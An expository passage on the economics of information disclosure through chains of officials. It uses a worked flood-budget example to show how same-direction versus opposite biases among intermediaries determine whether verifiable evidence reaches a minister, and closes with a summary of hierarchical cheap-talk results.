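When members who all want disclosure vote at the same time, unanimous refusal can be a Nash equilibrium. Deciding in turn rules this out. The last official in a chain knows that passing the report on will put it in front of the minister, and the official before can foresee what the last one will do. If they all want the minister to see the report, it gets through.

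In a 2020 study, Francesco Squintani considers networks of experts and decision makers in which officials disagree about what the decision maker should do. As Onuchic and Ramos summarise the result, verifiable information gets through a chain only if all the intermediaries are biased in the same direction relative to the decision maker.

An example, which is not Squintani's, shows why. A minister wants to spend exactly what flood defences need, which is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 100. Two officials handle the evidence in turn. One wants to spend 30 more than is needed, and the other 30 less. Without evidence, the minister spends the average, 50.

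1. If the need is 40, the first official would like to spend 70. Silence leads to 50, which is closer to 70 than 40 is, so this official blocks the report. The same reasoning applies to every need below 50.
2. If the need is 60, the second official would like to spend 30. Silence again leads to 50, which is closer to 30 than 60 is, so this official blocks the report, as for every need above 50.
3. Between them, the officials block everything. The minister learns nothing from silence and is right to spend 50.

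Now suppose both officials want to spend 30 more than the need. If the minister spends 50 when no report arrives, both officials block only reports of needs below 50. A minister who understands this spends 25 instead. Unravelling then continues as it does with a lone sender, until the minister spends 0 without a report. All the evidence gets through, although both officials are as biased as before.

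The minister can correct for a bias in a known direction, but if two officials have opposite biases, silence could mean that one is hiding a low need or that the other is hiding a high one. Onuchic and Ramos note that a single sender can create the same difficulty if the observer doesn't know which way the sender is biased. Seidmann and Winter (1997) and Giovannoni and Seidmann (2007) studied that case.

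The size of the disagreement also matters. If the two officials want to spend only 10 more and 10 less than the need, and silence still leads to a budget of 50, they block needs between 30 and 70. They both prefer to reveal any need outside that range, because a budget of 50 would then be too far from what either wants.

In the model of Onuchic and Ramos, a consensus team still discloses when every member has a good value. The two officials with large opposite biases never agree to disclose, because they care about the same number, the need, and whatever it is, at least one of them does not want the minister to know it.

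An official in these chains can stop evidence but can't alter it. *Hierarchical Cheap Talk* (2013), by Attila Ambrus, Eduardo Azevedo and Yuichiro Kamada, instead studies messages that nobody can verify, so each person can change the message before passing it on. If nobody randomises, adding an intermediary never helps the decision maker learn more, and the order of the intermediaries makes no difference. An intermediary can sometimes help when people do randomise, because the added noise makes exaggeration less rewarding for the original sender, who may then reveal more.
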